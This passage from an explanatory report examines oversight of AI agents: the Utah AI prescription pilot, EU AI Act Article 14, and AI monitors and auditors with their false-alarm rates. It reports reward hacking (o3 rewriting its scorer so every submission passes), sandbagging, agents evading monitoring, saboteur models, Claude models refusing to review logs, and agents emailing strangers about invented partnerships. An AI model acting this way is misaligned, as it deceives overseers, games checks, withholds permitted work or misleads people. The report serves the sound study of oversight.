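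Whether an AI system passes review can depend on how the company counts agreement. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians were to review its decisions for the first 250 patients as they happened and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first reviewer agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. The figure was 97 per cent when counting cases where either the first or a second physician agreed. The system would therefore miss a 95 per cent threshold like Nolla's on the first count but meet it on the second.

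Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such schedules make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, and it would be a serious fault for some treatments, but continuous review is worth little if the physician has begun approving prescriptions without checking them. The last stage, which reviews only a 10 per cent sample, is a greater weakness. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were faulty, the sample would include at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time, and on average nine of the ten patients would get no review unless they reported a problem. The state can use sampling to detect that the system is getting worse, but sampling doesn't protect each patient. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief from certain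 rules for twelve months and specifies that this is not an endorsement.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

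The law does not generally require a person to approve every action, although it requires two people to confirm most identifications by remote biometric systems. Anthropic argues that rules should not demand approval of each action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data on approval requests support it. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned that frameworks like this law list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. For example, Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

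The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

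## Can other AI systems do the reviewing?

AI reviewers can read far more of an agent's work than people can, and they are good at recognising blatant cheating in code. They are much worse at judging whether an idea is promising. When misconduct is rare, most of their alarms are false. An AI supervisor that keeps redirecting an agent can also make the result worse.

### When an AI reviewer should work

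The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows why people want AI reviewers. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 52 hours for each million tokens. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR's small team gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. AI reviewers can also apply the same instructions to the thousandth transcript as to the first, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study let more dangerous commands through as a session went on.

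METR warned that its AI reviewers might have made errors nobody had caught, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

AI review is most likely to work when judging the work is easier than doing it. Finding the factors of a large number can take a long search, but checking them takes only one multiplication. Similarly, a reviewer that couldn't write a working checkout program can still see when one only returns stored answers. This advantage disappears when the quality of the work depends on consequences the reviewer can't see. On the sign-up pages, even a strong model judge accepted four of the ten changes that brought no gain.

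The reviewer also needs evidence that the agent can't alter. An agent writes its own final report, but the computer it runs on can keep a separate log of every command and result. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested monitors with only the task and the report, and then with the complete log as well. It counted false alarms on honest failures separately, since a monitor that flags every failed run is of little use. A more capable monitor was better at telling cheating from honest failure. The study's main criterion for success still allowed false alarms on up to 20 per cent of honest failures, which would leave an owner whose agents often fail with many false alarms to check.

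### Critics, debate and trained auditors

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another system's work. Critics do well when the fault is concrete. Vaid's AI reviewer stopped nearly every shortcut. But the AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues used on the research agents' papers mixed serious objections with minor ones.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or another model decides which is right. Proponents hope that a flaw will be easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed it out. If one system argues that the shop's new checkout is ready and the other replies that it rejects foreign cards, the owner only has to try one. But if the owner can't test the disputed point, the more persuasive system may win even if it is wrong.

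Some evidence suggests that argument helps human judges. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement with other researchers was 53 per cent before the discussion and, for preferences held with strong confidence, 68 per cent afterwards. Some disagreements arose only because one person had misread a proposal, which is the kind of error a debate should correct. However, these discussions were between people, and neither side was trying to win.

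Developers can also train a model to review, but its training reward is then another proxy. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models that had hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. They first tried one reward for how concerning the findings were and another for success on a target with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

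Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. They also had to include harmless targets to keep false accusations rare, presumably because an auditor trained only on guilty targets is never penalised for accusing them all. In the best version, half of the targets in the training batch were harmless. The small auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the more powerful Claude Opus 4.6.

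Reviewers can combine such a system with human judgement. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and it covered only five models.

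### Recognising cheating in short programs

AI judges have had some of their best results on short programs. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. An AI judge then read each problem and the agent's final program. It classified the program as a legitimate attempt, reward hacking, or a heuristic, meaning a partial method that happens to work on many of the tests.

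On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in judging the solutions of two agents, Codex and Claude Code. GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases of reward hacking. But Gabor and colleagues found only about a dozen cases in all, and the rates they report for each agent imply that only about four of these were on problems with sound tests. They also checked by hand mainly the solutions that at least one method had flagged, so the figures would leave out cases that every method missed.

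Held-out tests added little to the judge's verdicts. Some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or mishandled an unusual case, and three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every test. In other runs, Claude Code stored answers but still failed the visible tests, so a search that started with programs that passed the visible tests would have missed these runs.

On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers. Codex stored answers for four of these nine problems and for one of the other 145. Every judge made errors on these nine too, although Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of GPT-5's errors debatable. An owner may therefore reduce cheating more by repairing faulty tests than by adding a better judge.

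These programs were also short enough to read at once. The programs in *SpecBench* were much larger, and the usual problem was that features failed when used together. A judge would have more trouble noticing this by reading the code.

### Reading the logs of longer jobs

Longer jobs leave records of many actions, so the reviewer has to find the misconduct before judging it. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains agent logs that human reviewers labelled for misbehaviour. The best AI monitors scored 0.96 for detecting reward hacking and 0.91 for detecting sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately hides what it can do. The score is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad log as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

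METR also edited the agents' written reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer or partly in other languages, and the scores changed little. This is reassuring, but the agents' actions may have given the monitors enough evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

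In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test as a pilot study, using GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original test and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They added a second collection of logs, covering risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They compared the auditors at the threshold where each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean logs. The strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives 98 per cent for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71 to 81 per cent for sandbagging.

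Some of the cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and explained in its reasoning why this would give it full marks. All the auditors flagged this case, but they missed some subtler ones. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to do badly and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. An agent that sandbagged for its own reasons might leave different traces.

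Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. A different prompt might have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An owner who switches to a newer reviewing model therefore can't assume that it will do the job.

A reviewer that reads logs one at a time will also miss failures that become visible only when somebody compares several logs, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. If 50 agents at the shop each give the same customer a small discount, every log looks harmless, but together the agents have given away the stock.

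### Why most alarms can be false

A reviewer that catches 98 per cent of misconduct and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of clean logs sounds dependable. Yet OpenTools' account of the study gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. This can happen because there are far more clean logs than bad ones. The share of alarms that are real is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of logs that contain misconduct, r the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of clean logs that it wrongly flags. The table applies this to 100,000 logs, with r at 98 per cent.

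| Logs with misconduct | Real catches | False alarms if f is 5% | Alarms that are real | False alarms if f is 1% | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,000 | 2,500 | 95% | 500 | 99% |
| 3.3% | 3,234 | 4,835 | 40% | 967 | 77% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% | 980 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | 999 | 9% |

At these error rates, a reviewer would raise three false alarms for every two catches if about 3.3 per cent of logs contained misconduct. The real rate depends on the setting and on what counts as misconduct. Zhang found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2 per cent of coding sessions. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for office work, describes an audit that confirmed reward hacking in 4 of 4,352 runs, or about 0.1 per cent, all of them attempts at the same task. The audit counted only cases where a specific action could be linked to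 manipulation of the evaluation, so it may have missed some.

At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need 424 hours to find 98 real cases, or more than four hours per case. AI review would have reduced an impossible amount of reading, but the amount left would still be very large.

Better detectors help. *hacktrace* (2026) presents one, trained on labelled runs, that caught 98 per cent of coding shortcuts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of clean runs. But such results may not carry over to other settings. Another detector in the same comparison caught 92 per cent of shortcuts overall but only 71 per cent where agents could edit the tests.

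An owner could also have a second AI reviewer check every alarm. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 96 real cases and about 250 false alarms would remain in the bottom row at 5 per cent, so 28 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. The actual gain would be smaller, because two language models are likely to make mistakes on the same confusing logs.

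Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are unsuitable where an owner must catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The owner doesn't need to know which alarms are false for that, only how many to expect:

p = (share of logs flagged − f) / (r − f)

If the reviewer flags 6.86 per cent of all logs, catches 98 per cent of those with misconduct (r) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those without it (f), the estimated rate of misconduct is 2 per cent. The estimate also becomes unreliable when misconduct is very rare. If f is really 5.1 per cent, the estimate is wrong by about 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters when the true rate is 2 per cent but makes the estimate double the true rate when that rate is 0.1 per cent.

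Audits might also deter misconduct without catching most of it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in an economic model that rare random audits are enough to deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't find out in advance when an audit will come. If an agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make misconduct harder to conceal or less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping. In the model, stronger auditing also leads undeterred agents to hide their violations better. The result assumes that agents respond to the penalties the developer builds into their objective.

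### Judging research proposals

Reviewers can usually find evidence of what happened in logs, but they have to judge a research proposal before anyone knows how the work will turn out. *TASTE* mainly tests whether models can do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions about AI safety. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which researchers were strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart overall on a five-point scale. For these 92 pairs, they estimated that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time.

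The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, or on about 55 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, so one such score is not very surprising in a study that tested many models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how well each one answered it.

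Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so the results are too imprecise for ranking the models. They do suggest that a model can be very good at carrying out tasks without being good at choosing between research proposals. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

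The human judgments used as the standard have limits too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would succeed.

*InsightPro* (2026) reported a more favourable result. Three experts and several AI judges scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields on six qualities, including novelty and importance. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.) The ideas came from six systems, and some may have been clearly weaker, which would make it easier for a judge to agree with the experts.

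Both experts and models had the most difficulty judging soundness, meaning whether the proposed method would support the conclusion. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested this directly. With an ordinary prompt, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B identified only 5.4 per cent of the unsound proposals and approved all the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it identified 55.6 per cent of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. An agent reviewed with the ordinary prompt would nearly always receive approval, so the review would rarely give it a reason to change direction.

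### A symptom detector that stopped finding cases

The AI reviewers described so far only delivered verdicts. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one supervises an agent that is trying to improve itself. The team, at Massachusetts General Hospital, used Pythia, a system that writes and revises instructions for finding a symptom in doctors' notes. It ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024.

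Clinicians had labelled 400 notes for three symptoms: shortness of breath, chest pain and the "brain fog" that can follow Covid. Pythia worked on 200 development notes, and the researchers kept the other 200 to test the result. Pythia started with only the name of the symptom and had seven rounds to improve its instructions. In each round, one agent classified the notes, a second explained the mistakes, and a third rewrote the instructions to avoid them. If a revision lowered the score on the development notes, Pythia went back to the previous instructions.

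The score was F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of cases missed. A detector that finds no cases scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Brain fog appeared in 3 per cent of the notes, or about 6 of the 200 in each set. From round to round, Pythia swung between finding every case and finding none. It would add exclusions to reduce false alarms, lose real cases, and then overcorrect. In rounds 3 and 6 it found no cases in the held-out notes, yet its accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent. Labelling every note negative would be right for about 194 of the 200, which is 97 per cent. At 95 per cent, Pythia had missed all six cases and raised four false alarms.

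The researchers then tried two kinds of AI supervisor. A "guiding agent" watched each round and, when the score didn't improve, told Pythia to abandon its approach and try another. A "selector agent" let all seven rounds finish and then picked the version with the best F1 on the development notes. It picked round 1 for all three symptoms, so the first column of scores in the table also shows the selector's results.

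| Symptom | Round 1, held-out notes | Round 7, held-out notes | With the guide, development notes | With the guide, held-out notes | Best round in hindsight, held-out notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog (3% of notes) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

For brain fog, the guide produced the best score on the development notes, but the resulting detector found no cases in new notes. The team's own web article, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), describes the guide as making the swings more violent. The paper instead reports that the guide reduced the swings on the development notes but made the overfitting worse, meaning that the instructions suited those 200 notes and failed on others. The damage varied by symptom. The guided detector was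 as good as the selector's for shortness of breath and somewhat worse for chest pain.

The difference probably comes from how much each supervisor let the development notes influence the instructions. Six cases are very few to learn from, and a rule that fixes one of them may depend on a phrase that no other doctor uses. Each time the guide told Pythia to look for a higher score, the system had another chance to find such a rule. The selector used the scores only once, to choose among seven finished versions, which carries at most 2.8 bits of information. Cagan and colleagues add that Pythia wrote those versions without knowing the selection criterion. This is only partly true, because the system was already undoing revisions that lowered the same score.

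Selection prevented the collapse but did not show that self-improvement had worked, because the selector always chose the first version and the six later rounds contributed nothing to it. For brain fog, round 2 would have scored 0.44, but the development notes contained too few cases to show this. The selector's version scored 331 per cent higher than an expert's list of search terms on brain fog, but the list was a weak baseline because it flagged every note. For shortness of breath, the list scored 0.79 and the selector's version 0.75.

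Three symptoms, one hospital's notes and one system are too little to support a general rule against steering. With six cases, finding or missing a single one changes the detection rate by 17 percentage points. The results only partly support the paper's claim that rarer symptoms suffer more, because chest pain was rarer than shortness of breath but suffered less. In the *Cadence* experiments, frequent guidance from a second model helped coding agents solve tasks they had failed alone. The second model inspected the work itself, while Pythia's guide reacted to a score based on a handful of cases.

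Picking the best of several attempts also works only if none of them has been used yet. A hospital can try seven sets of instructions on old notes and discard six without affecting a patient. This would not have worked for the AI Village agents that emailed strangers about invented partnerships, because the strangers would already have received every version.
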